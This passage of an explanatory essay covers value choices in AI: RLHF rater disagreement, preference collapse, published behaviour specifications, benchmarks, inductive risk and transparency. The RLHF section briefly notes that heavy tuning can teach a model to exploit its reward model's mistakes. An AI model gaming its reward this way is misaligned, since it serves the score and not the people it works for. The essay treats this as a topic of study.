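Amsterdam's Smart Check used caseworkers' past judgements to learn which applications look suspicious. Chat assistants also learn from people's judgements, often about which of two answers is better. A language model trained only to predict text will continue an insulting text as readily as a polite one, so developers train it further on what people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

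### Who compares the answers

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a model already tuned on examples of good answers. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons (one public dataset has 112,000 for training) to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers. They then tune the language model to write answers that score highly. Too much tuning can teach the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

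Someone has to choose the raters and tell them what "better" means. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe how two AI companies did this differently in early projects. Anthropic largely let its raters follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that varied data would make up for lighter checking. OpenAI chose its raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, which probably makes the data more consistent but also gives the researchers' opinions more weight. Anthropic's approach includes more opinions, but only those of the people who took the job.

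Clearer instructions would help only up to a point. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired, can't concentrate and wants to know why. A rater who cares most about accuracy might choose the answer that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours. A second might prefer the answer that sends the user to a doctor, and a third might choose the advice to relax and sleep, to spare the user anxiety. All of these aims are reasonable, but the dataset records only which answer the rater chose, so nobody who trains on it later can tell which aim the rater put first.

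Raters therefore often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 23% between raters in one of the same two projects and 37% between raters and researchers in the other. Developers have to decide whether to average this disagreement away as noise or treat it as information about how people differ.

### How much of a minority view survives

The standard reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, and exp(x) means e to the power x, the probability that a rater prefers A is

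P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. The gap would be the same if every rater picked A six times in ten, or if 60% of raters always picked A and the rest always picked B. It would also be the same if those who picked A barely cared and those who picked B found A offensive.

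The developers then decide how hard to tune. They set a number, β, that multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller β means harder tuning. Xiao and colleagues give a formula for the result of perfect tuning. For two answers, it comes down to

new odds of A to B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

With a 60% preference for A, this multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the tuned model would then choose A over B.

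| β | If A and B start equally likely | If B starts nine times as likely as A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 12% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with a β of 1 makes it reproduce the raters' split. With a β of 0.1, it gives the answer that 40% of raters preferred less than 2% of the time. An engineer could choose 0.1 because it produces a higher average reward, without considering those raters.

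The last column shows a different problem, in which the starting model's tendency to produce B outweighs the majority's preference for A, even though that tendency did not come from the raters. At a β of 1, A appears only 14% of the time. If the starting model had favoured B by 99 to 1, A would appear about 1.5% of the time.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that a lopsided starting model can cause this even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Lopsided starting models also seem to be common. When they sampled pairs of answers from a version of Llama-2, an openly available model, the starting model often gave one answer nearly all the probability. They suspect that answer length is part of the reason, since each additional word makes a particular text less probable.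 If so, a view might lose out partly because it takes longer to explain.

Removing the penalty would make things worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result that a model tuned for reward alone always gives the highest-scoring answer. A 51% majority for one answer is enough to eliminate the other.

Stopping the tuning early reduces the bias but does not remove it. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of an answer's probability. With perfect tuning, the model would then choose A 60% of the time wherever it started. It would also sometimes produce gibberish, so in practice they apply the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. The method reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model, but a considerable mismatch remained. Their measure of it was 1.57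 on Llama-2, against 2.23 with the standard penalty, and 0.68 on a smaller model, against 1.16. In one set of runs the answers also became longer, averaging up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 131.

Matching the raters' split is desirable for only some questions. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain that asks whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know how many customers want each. But if 40% of raters wrongly believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that agreed with them 40% of the time would misinform people. And a user who asks once about a contested moral question would get one side's answer at random, when an answer explaining both sides might be better. Developers have to decide which questions call for matching the split, and people will disagree about that too.

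### Writing the choices down

Developers can state some of these choices in a behaviour specification, a public document that sets out how a model should act. Anthropic announced a new one for its Claude models in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that the 84-page constitution is meant to instil "good judgment" instead of hard-coding a list of rules. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, which makes it harder for the public to scrutinise.

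OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec also contains a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This chain is also a value choice, because it determines whose wishes prevail when a business and its customer want different things.

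Publishing a specification lets critics object to specific sentences, which they can't do with a million clicks by anonymous raters. The specification is less useful as evidence of what a model will do. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution, and promises to report where that behaviour departs from the company's intentions. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

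Because both companies rely on judgement, their documents leave a lot undecided. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the Spec solid but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure this kind of latitude, which they call alignment discretion. They used two datasets of human comparisons and 21 principles that an earlier Anthropic project had used as a starting set when consulting the public. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better, if either did. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either favoured the same answer or favoured neither.

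Even when the principles agreed, human raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong, because a rater may have had a good reason that was not among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the answers. GPT-4o's own choices went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also judged which answers the principles favoured.

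Buyl and colleagues' results on training are more troubling. They ranked the principles by how strongly each rater or model favoured them in conflicts, and compared the rankings. Two reward models they trained on Anthropic's data ordered 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The two language models they tuned with such reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs, about the same as before tuning (69% and 39%). Developers could therefore choose their raters carefully and still get a model with different priorities. However, the models were tested by asking them to choose between answers, and their priorities may differ when they write answers themselves.

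Rewriting the principles has limits. Making them more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered, and adding principles to cover those cases creates more conflicts. Judges have the same difficulty with the law, but they usually publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn them. Raters usually just pick an answer without giving reasons. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't make up for this unless its stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to include the reasons for discretionary decisions. Collecting these would take more time and money, but reviewers could then check them.

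### Whether the values can wait until the end

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes the technical part of alignment, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, from the normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel argues that the two can't be fully separated, because the way engineers build a system affects which values they can put into it. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to maximise reward, which fits moral theories that judge actions by their consequences more easily than theories on which some actions are wrong whatever good they do. Gabriel therefore questions whether one group of people can write the specification and leave engineers to make the model follow it.

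There is a good case for separating the technical and ethical questions as far as possible. Developers need a way to make a model follow its specification whether a company or a citizens' assembly wrote it, and would need one even if everybody agreed about ethics. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defines alignment narrowly as building AI that tries to do what its operator wants. Engineers can work on that without settling what the operator ought to want. A clear division could also help democratic control, since people can debate a written document without understanding training parameters such as β.

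But the RLHF example supports Gabriel. Even if a public body chose the raters, approved every instruction and obtained a perfect reward model, the penalty might still make the tuned model ignore 40% of the raters. Somebody who understands both the mathematics and what the public body meant has to translate "respect minority views" into a setting. The narrow definition also leaves open whether a model should follow people's literal instructions, their intentions or their considered interests, which Gabriel also distinguishes. The division of labour can still work if whoever writes the specification can also question the technical settings.

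### What a test rewards

Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scoring rules of popular benchmarks influence what developers improve next. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare benchmarks to IQ tests. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling people intelligent both describes their abilities and praises them. A test of intelligence therefore depends on a view of which abilities matter. Some psychologists have tried to avoid this by studying a statistical factor that many mental tasks share, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that technical considerations alone can't determine which research is significant. They conclude that benchmark designers can't avoid value choices and should document them.

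Often nobody makes these value choices deliberately. The bioethicist Ricky Mouser argues in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, that a benchmark may catch on because its data are easy to get and its score is easy to calculate, which has little to do with whether it measures the right thing. Researchers then copy the most popular papers. By the time ethicists or regulators get involved, researchers have already settled the moral trade-offs through their choice of metric.

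Two recent benchmarks show how designers' aims shape a test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 extremely difficult academic questions, and its designers rejected any question that the leading models could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models do easy things. In one of its 544 prompts, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

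Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. When every try had to be correct, they averaged 85.8%. Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who can check an answer and ask again might care most about the 100%. A company that leaves a model to work unsupervised should care more about consistency, because a 23-step job with a 97% chance of success at each step would fail more often than not if errors were independent.

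*Humanity's First Exam* also reflects value choices. It includes only questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong and that had "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. This is a good way to find embarrassing weaknesses, but it probably makes 85.8% a poor estimate of the models' reliability on ordinary easy tasks. Images also appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. With fewer images, the same models would probably have looked more dependable.

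## Can engineers keep values out of their part of the work?

The hospital software, Smart Check and the chat assistants all involved value choices. An engineer could reply that none of these were engineering choices, because the hospital decides what to predict, the city decides what counts as fair, and the engineer only does the mathematics. Two arguments from the philosophy of science challenge this division of labour. One starts from the possibility of error, and the other from the fact that many different models fit the same data.

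### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it forces scientists to make ethical judgements:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
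4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Suppose tests make it 95% likely that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and 95% likely that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A factory could reasonably ship the buckles, but shipping the drug would be monstrous.

Rudner deliberately set aside easier arguments, such as that values influence which problems scientists study, or that scientists have prejudices like everyone else. A defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault to minimise. The argument from inductive risk concerns a step that even a perfect scientist would have to take, whether or not they noticed taking it. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan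 Project had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves.

Scientists often follow a convention instead, such as testing at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a one in twenty chance of finding an effect where there is none. The fourth premise still applies, because a statistician who always uses 5% accepts the same risk of error for drugs as for buckles.

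In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument and extended it to earlier stages of research. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as showing tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes poisoning more likely. So the pathologists faced inductive risk before anyone decided whether to accept a hypothesis.

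In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument to machine learning. If a program that recognises human shapes only switches on the lights in an office, 75% accuracy is annoying but tolerable, but the same program should be nearly perfect if it helps a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. An engineer who doesn't know what the program is for can't judge whether it is accurate enough.

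### Leaving the decision to the client

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a scientist is testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard for everybody doesn't help, because the vet would then have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

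Suppose the batch has a 0.1% chance of containing active virus. If the vet thinks using a bad batch is 100 times as bad as wasting a good one, then by the threshold rule from the skin cancer example, the vet should use any batch with a risk below about 1%, including this one. If the doctor thinks it is 100,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.001%, so the doctor should reject the batch even though they agree completely about the evidence.

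In the machine-learning version of this proposal, the engineer measures how many melanomas a model catches and how many false alarms it raises at every possible threshold. The hospital gets the resulting curve and chooses a threshold. Johnson finds a similar division of labour in the manual for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The manual describes five steps (assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation), and the software belongs to the first. One court might use a score to decide on bail, and another to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. The software's maker can say that these are the courts' decisions.

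Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who report that a hypothesis has a 90% probability are accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%, and so face the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis either. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can be 90% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal had "great difficulties". It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and it does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

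Publishing a number also differs from privately having a degree of confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but rebuilds it on the form in which scientists must communicate their results and on the difference between private and public decisions. The form matters in COMPAS, for example, which gives courts a score from one to ten, so somebody had to decide which defendants would look equally risky to a judge.

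### Choices that come before the threshold

Even a full curve reflects earlier choices, most obviously the choice of target. If a model predicts medical costs, no threshold will make it a good way to find sick patients. The data matter too. If pathologists have labelled doubtful slides as harmless, the model's "false alarms" will include slides that a more cautious pathologist would also have flagged.

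The loss function, a formula for how much each mistake counts during training, is harder for a client to notice. Training adjusts the model to make the total as small as it can. Suppose a hospital wants to predict next year's costs for two kinds of patient. Nine in ten patients of the first kind will cost $1,000, and the tenth will cost $50,000. Every patient of the second kind will cost $3,000. The model can't predict which patients of the first kind will be expensive.

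| Loss function | Best prediction, first kind | Best prediction, second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the error | $5,900 (the average) | $3,000 |
| Size of the error | $1,000 (the median) | $3,000 |

A model trained to minimise squared errors ranks the first kind of patient above the second, while one trained to minimise plain errors reverses the order. Each model is as accurate as possible by its own standard. If the hospital has nurses for only half of these patients, the loss function determines which half gets one, and moving the cut-off afterwards can't change the order.

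The problem is smaller when the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Several common loss functions lead to the same, correct probabilities if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. But no hospital has unlimited data, and an engineer usually has to choose between several imperfect models. Suppose two models check 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. When set to catch 95 of the melanomas, model C raises 1,500 false alarms and model D raises 3,000. When set to catch only 70, C raises 600 and D raises 200. A clinic that most wants to avoid missed cancers should want C, and one with very few specialists might prefer D, so an engineer who delivers only one of the models favours one of these clinics over the other.

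A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the engineer should pass these questions to the client as well. The hospital can choose the target, and the engineer can hand over both curves. This reply preserves much of the proposal, since nothing so far shows that the engineer must have the final say. But building a model involves hundreds of small decisions, too many for any client to consider. The engineer has to pick out the ones important enough to raise, and doing so requires views about harm, because their importance depends partly on how much they matter to the people the system might harm.

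Johnson makes two further objections to the probabilities-only view. The first is that most machine-learning programs don't stop at probabilities, because people use them to automate decisions. That is true, but it shows only that somebody must set a threshold before a car can brake by itself, and that could be a regulator instead of an engineer. The second objection, which is stronger, draws on research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often increasing sentencing disparities. The judges' official freedom to ignore a score is a poor excuse for an engineer who can foresee that they will defer to it.

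### More than one model fits the data

The second argument would apply even if nobody were going to act on the model's output. Take three data points, at which x is 1, 2 and 3 and y is also 1, 2 and 3. The obvious pattern is y = x. But every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

also passes exactly through all three points, whatever the value of c, because the extra term is zero at each of them. At x = 4 the formula gives 4 + 6c. The prediction is 4 if c is 0, 10 if c is 1, and −2 if c is −1. Almost everybody would choose c = 0, but the three points don't favour it over the others. Philosophers call this underdetermination. More data would rule out some curves but would always leave infinitely many, so something besides the data has to select a model.

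Traditionally, scientists are thought to choose theories by epistemic values. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. According to the value-free ideal, an engineer may use values like these to choose between models, but not ethical or political ones. Johnson argues that even an engineer with superhuman abilities couldn't meet this ideal, using two arguments from the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

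Kuhn's list of criteria for choosing between theories includes consistency with what scientists already accept. Longino pointed out that if accepted theories have helped to hide the oppression of women, preferring consistency helps to keep it hidden, and some feminist scientists have therefore preferred novelty. If someone needs political reasons to choose between consistency and novelty, the choice isn't purely epistemic.

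The other argument is that a value such as simplicity can carry the political assumptions of the society where it is applied. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, which left many of them unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case. Even if it was a factual error that better trials would have caught, someone had to decide whether looking for a difference between the sexes was worth the trouble, and that decision depends on how much it matters if women get the wrong dose.

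Sterkenburg argues in *Values in Machine Learning* that some of these arguments draw their conclusions too quickly. Engineers need assumptions beyond the data, but it doesn't follow that those assumptions are ethical or political. They may simply be beliefs about the subject. Sterkenburg's example is a 1989 program that read handwritten digits. Its designers made a good assumption about images, that a pattern detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in another, so they used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image.

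The theorist Ravit Dotan has tried to strengthen the case for values with "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. Sterkenburg replies that these theorems only make underdetermination precise. An engineer still needs assumptions, and can still choose them because they are likely to be true. David Hume's argument that nothing can ultimately justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past doesn't help the case for values, because it would mean that ethical values can't justify the assumption either.

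But Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that machine learning is value-free. The digit reader's designers wanted it to make as few mistakes as possible, but the standard training procedure can't work directly with a simple count of mistakes. They used squared error instead, a convenient choice that the evidence didn't require. Their data came from postcodes on mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and the program had trouble with handwriting styles missing from the training set. Sterkenburg also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the design of a learning algorithm from the rest of the project, where social and ethical considerations are more obvious.

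Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with ethical values. It probably depends on the case. Squared error in a digit reader is unlikely to wrong anyone, but in the hospital example it determines who gets a nurse. Underdetermination shows that engineers must make choices that the data don't settle, but which of these are also ethical ones depends on their likely consequences. Inductive risk is the more useful argument here because it is directly about consequences. Sterkenburg sets it aside but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument.

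Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues more concretely that systems like COMPAS contain values because people had to make trade-offs to build them. According to Sterkenburg's summary, Biddle finds these trade-offs in how developers frame the problem, choose the data, balance accuracy against explainability, define fairness, design the outputs and decide how much to disclose. The argument doesn't prove that every conceivable algorithm involves ethical values, but a court that is thinking of buying COMPAS doesn't need such a proof.

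Some choices concern only which epistemic values to pursue and how. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, divides these into value specification and value choice. Specification makes a vague aim definite. A team that wants its program to use few computing resources could measure its running time, the number of arithmetic operations, or the number of passes through the data. A laboratory with faster chips would look better on the first measure without doing any less computation. Value choice arises when two good aims conflict. Medical records from a poorly served area may make a dataset more representative, but they may also be full of gaps. Leaving them out for the sake of data quality is a respectable scientific decision, but the resulting model may work worse for people who already get worse care.

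Ratti adds that tools can change what scientists aim for. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain how a disease works, but the best machine-learning models in cancer genomics are too complex to yield such an explanation. The models are good at sorting tumours into types, so biologists who adopt them have a reason to put classification first.

### Why these choices go unnoticed

In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it. Engineers have more opportunity to see the choices built into these programs, but their training and incentives may direct their attention elsewhere.

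Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for values in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. They read the papers line by line and recorded how each paper justified its project and which qualities it presented as merits. They identified 59 such values, of which the most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

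These figures describe what researchers wrote, and some may have worried about harms without mentioning them. Researchers developing a new training method may also have had no particular use in mind. The sample ends in 2019, and NeurIPS began asking authors about the wider impact of their work in 2020. Still, students learn what counts as a contribution from highly cited papers, and in these papers they would have found many reasons to care about performance but almost none to ask whom errors might harm.

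Another cause is abstraction, one of the most useful habits in computer science. Programmers manage complexity by treating each part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and ignoring everything else. Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five errors that can result. The most basic is to draw the box too small. An engineer might show that COMPAS scores are fair by some measure without studying how judges use them, although the judges decide who goes to prison. Engineers may also move a system to a setting it wasn't designed for, or assume that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness. They can overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. They may also fail to consider that the best solution might involve no new technology, which is roughly the point Amsterdam's Participation Council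 was making to the city.

Nobody could build a large program without abstraction, so using it isn't a mistake in itself. But an engineer who leaves the judge out of the description of the system will find no ethical questions in what remains, and may conclude that there are none.

### Who should choose

Engineers can make sensible value choices, as the designers of the digit reader did, but the arguments above don't show that they should make them alone. Rudner's argument requires someone to judge how serious a mistake would be, and a patient or a dermatologist may be better placed to judge that than a programmer. Jeffrey's example of the doctor and the vet is a good reason to leave as many of these judgments as possible to the people who know what is at stake in each use.

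Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, modelled on those that oversee research on human subjects. A board could question a loss function only if someone had first explained that it made a difference, and usually only engineers can do that. Hospital staff are unlikely to have an opinion about squared errors, but an engineer can ask them whether nurses should go first to patients with a one in ten chance of needing very expensive care or to patients who are certain to need a moderate amount.

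## What does transparency require, and for whom?

Whether information makes a system transparent depends on who receives it and what they want to do with it. The High-Level Expert Group made transparency one of its seven requirements for AI. Andrada, Clowes and Smart write in *Varieties of Transparency* that the group's guidelines call for traceable systems, explanations suited to the audience, and honesty about when people are dealing with a machine, but never define transparency.

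*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency relative to an audience and a purpose. Something is transparent when information about it is available, accessible, understandable and relevant, and is sufficient for that audience to achieve that purpose. The paper calls this moral transparency when the purpose is to work out how the thing supports or conflicts with people's values.

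A bank's loan-scoring program can fail each of these conditions separately. The number of refused applicants who would have repaid is unavailable, because the bank never lent them money. The bank may know how often it refuses people over 60 but not disclose it, which makes the figure inaccessible. It could send an applicant the program's source code, which most people can't understand. Or it could tell the applicant that the program is right 90% of the time, which is irrelevant to someone who wants to know why they were turned down.

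Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness. Openness is an attitude that people and organisations can have, while transparency is a state of affairs. Edward Snowden's leaks made American surveillance more transparent, although the National Security Agency had not been open about it. A bank can be open without being transparent if it publishes thousands of pages that no customer can follow.

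Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that people use "transparency" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people trying to understand them. The definition covers both, since it includes whether an expert could understand the system and whether this particular audience can. Another sense is harder to reconcile with these. Engineers and philosophers of technology sometimes call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it, as a driver stops noticing the steering wheel. Andrada and colleagues describe this as seeing through a technology instead of seeing into it. In that sense, a program is very transparent to a loan officer who approves whatever it recommends, but a regulator would probably be alarmed by such use.

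### One loan, three audiences

Suppose the program starts everyone at 40 points, adds one point for every €100 of monthly income and takes off three points for every €100 of monthly debt repayments. The bank lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €2,000 and repays €500 scores 45, and the bank refuses the loan.

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which figures the bank used, why they led to a refusal and how to appeal. The bank could explain that it counted €500 in repayments, and that the applicant would have qualified with €333 or less. The applicant might then notice that the €500 includes a car loan they paid off last year.

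An auditor needs thousands of decisions, rather than one refusal, to tell whether the bank treats older applicants fairly. The auditor also needs error rates for each age group, the source of the training data and an account of how staff use the scores. The bank may have to create some of this information, for instance by lending to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off and seeing how many repay. That would cost money, so someone has to decide how much to spend on finding out whether the program is turning away good borrowers.

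A competitor wants the formula in order to copy it. If the bank reports exact scores, three made-up applications are enough to find it:

| Monthly income | Monthly repayments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €0 | 60 |
| €3,000 | €0 | 70 |
| €2,000 | €500 | 45 |

The first two rows show that €1,000 of income adds 10 points, so the starting score must be 40. The first and third show that €500 of repayments subtracts 15 points. It would take 21 well-chosen applications to work out a program that added up 20 characteristics in this way. More complicated models require more applications, but the method is similar.

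Keeping the scores secret would not fully protect the bank either. The useful answer to the applicant was that repayments are limited to €333 at an income of €2,000. A second applicant, with an income of €3,000, would learn that their limit is €667. Anyone with both answers could work out the bank's whole dividing line between approval and refusal. The bank can round the figures, but any useful explanation of a refusal will give something away. It seems fair to make the bank accept this, because the applicant needs the information to contest the refusal and the competitor has no claim to it.

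Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to people's relationships to the system. Those who design or use it owe information to the people it affects and to those responsible for checking it, such as auditors, journalists and civil society groups. A competitor may also be a customer or a campaigner, but wanting to copy the product is not a reason for disclosure.

### What makes a system opaque

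In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand what the company discloses. Or the model may be so large and complex that even its makers can't follow how it reaches a result, because the program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers to fit its data, and the resulting steps don't have to make sense to a human.

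Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to examine the opacity that defeats experts. Creel distinguishes three levels at which an expert can understand a system:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule.
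- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

The bank could have any one of these without the others. Its analysts may fully understand the scoring rule without knowing that a programmer entered yearly income where the rule expects monthly. Even if the rule and the code are both correct, the bank may refuse good applicants one night because a credit agency's data failed to arrive.

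These problems have different remedies. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook et al., 2023) likewise suggests that no single strategy for transparency is best everywhere.

| Source of opacity | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Publication, or inspection by an auditor who keeps the details confidential |
| Lack of technical skill | Reasons in plain language, or help from an adviser |
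| An algorithm nobody can state | A simpler model, or tests of how outputs change with inputs |
| Code nobody can follow | Independent code review, and code divided into parts that people can check separately |
| An unrecorded run | Logs of the data, software version and hardware used |

Campaigners often ask companies to publish their source code. This lets programmers inspect how a system works, but most applicants can't read code. Even programmers may not learn much from the code of a learned model, because it can be a short set of instructions for multiplying numbers, while everything the model has learned is in the numbers.

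When a complex model can't be made fully transparent, Creel recommends seeking whichever partial transparency suits the task. Some philosophers of science have concluded that scientists should instead stop insisting on transparency and judge such models by their record, but a record may not show every mistake. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and some were dismayed by a proposal to let a learned model choose which. If the model wrongly discards an interesting kind of collision, the mistake may never show up in its record, because the evidence is gone. The bank is in a similar position with the people it refuses. Even if it can't state its model's rule, it can log the data behind each decision, and would then discover that the credit agency's figures were missing.

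### Whether openness is owed for its own sake

Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi argued in 2009 that transparency is a "pro-ethical" condition, which can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle in itself. It enables accountability and informed consent, which depend on information, but can impair them if the information is false, inadequate or too plentiful to use. It can also conflict with principles that restrict information, such as privacy. On this view, whether a bank should be more transparent depends on which other values a particular disclosure would serve or damage.

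The opposing view is that people with power over others owe them openness as a matter of respect. The media ethicist Patrick Lee Plaisance, whom Hayes and colleagues quote, describes transparent behaviour as forthright communication with anyone who has a legitimate stake in the outcome. Suppose auditors have shown that a bank's program never makes a mistake, and the program denies a loan to someone who certainly could not have repaid it. The applicant has no grounds for appeal and can't improve their position, so an explanation would achieve very little. Many people would still think the bank wrongs the applicant by refusing to give one.

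Turilli and Floridi could reply that the explanation serves respect for persons, so it is still a means to another value. But giving reasons may be part of treating someone with respect, much as an apology is part of making amends. If so, the bank can't replace the explanation with something more efficient. This argument is persuasive for applicants but applies only to people over whom the bank has power. For auditors and the general public, the case for transparency still depends on what they can do with the information.

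Hayes and colleagues combine the two views. They value transparency mainly for what it supports, but they base the duty to answer to affected people partly on respect for their agency. They accept that a company may use a program that nobody can fully interpret if it can show that the program does no disproportionate harm. They would not hold the program to a higher standard than a human decision-maker, but they are more reluctant to allow such programs in high-risk uses.

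### Seeing without the power to act

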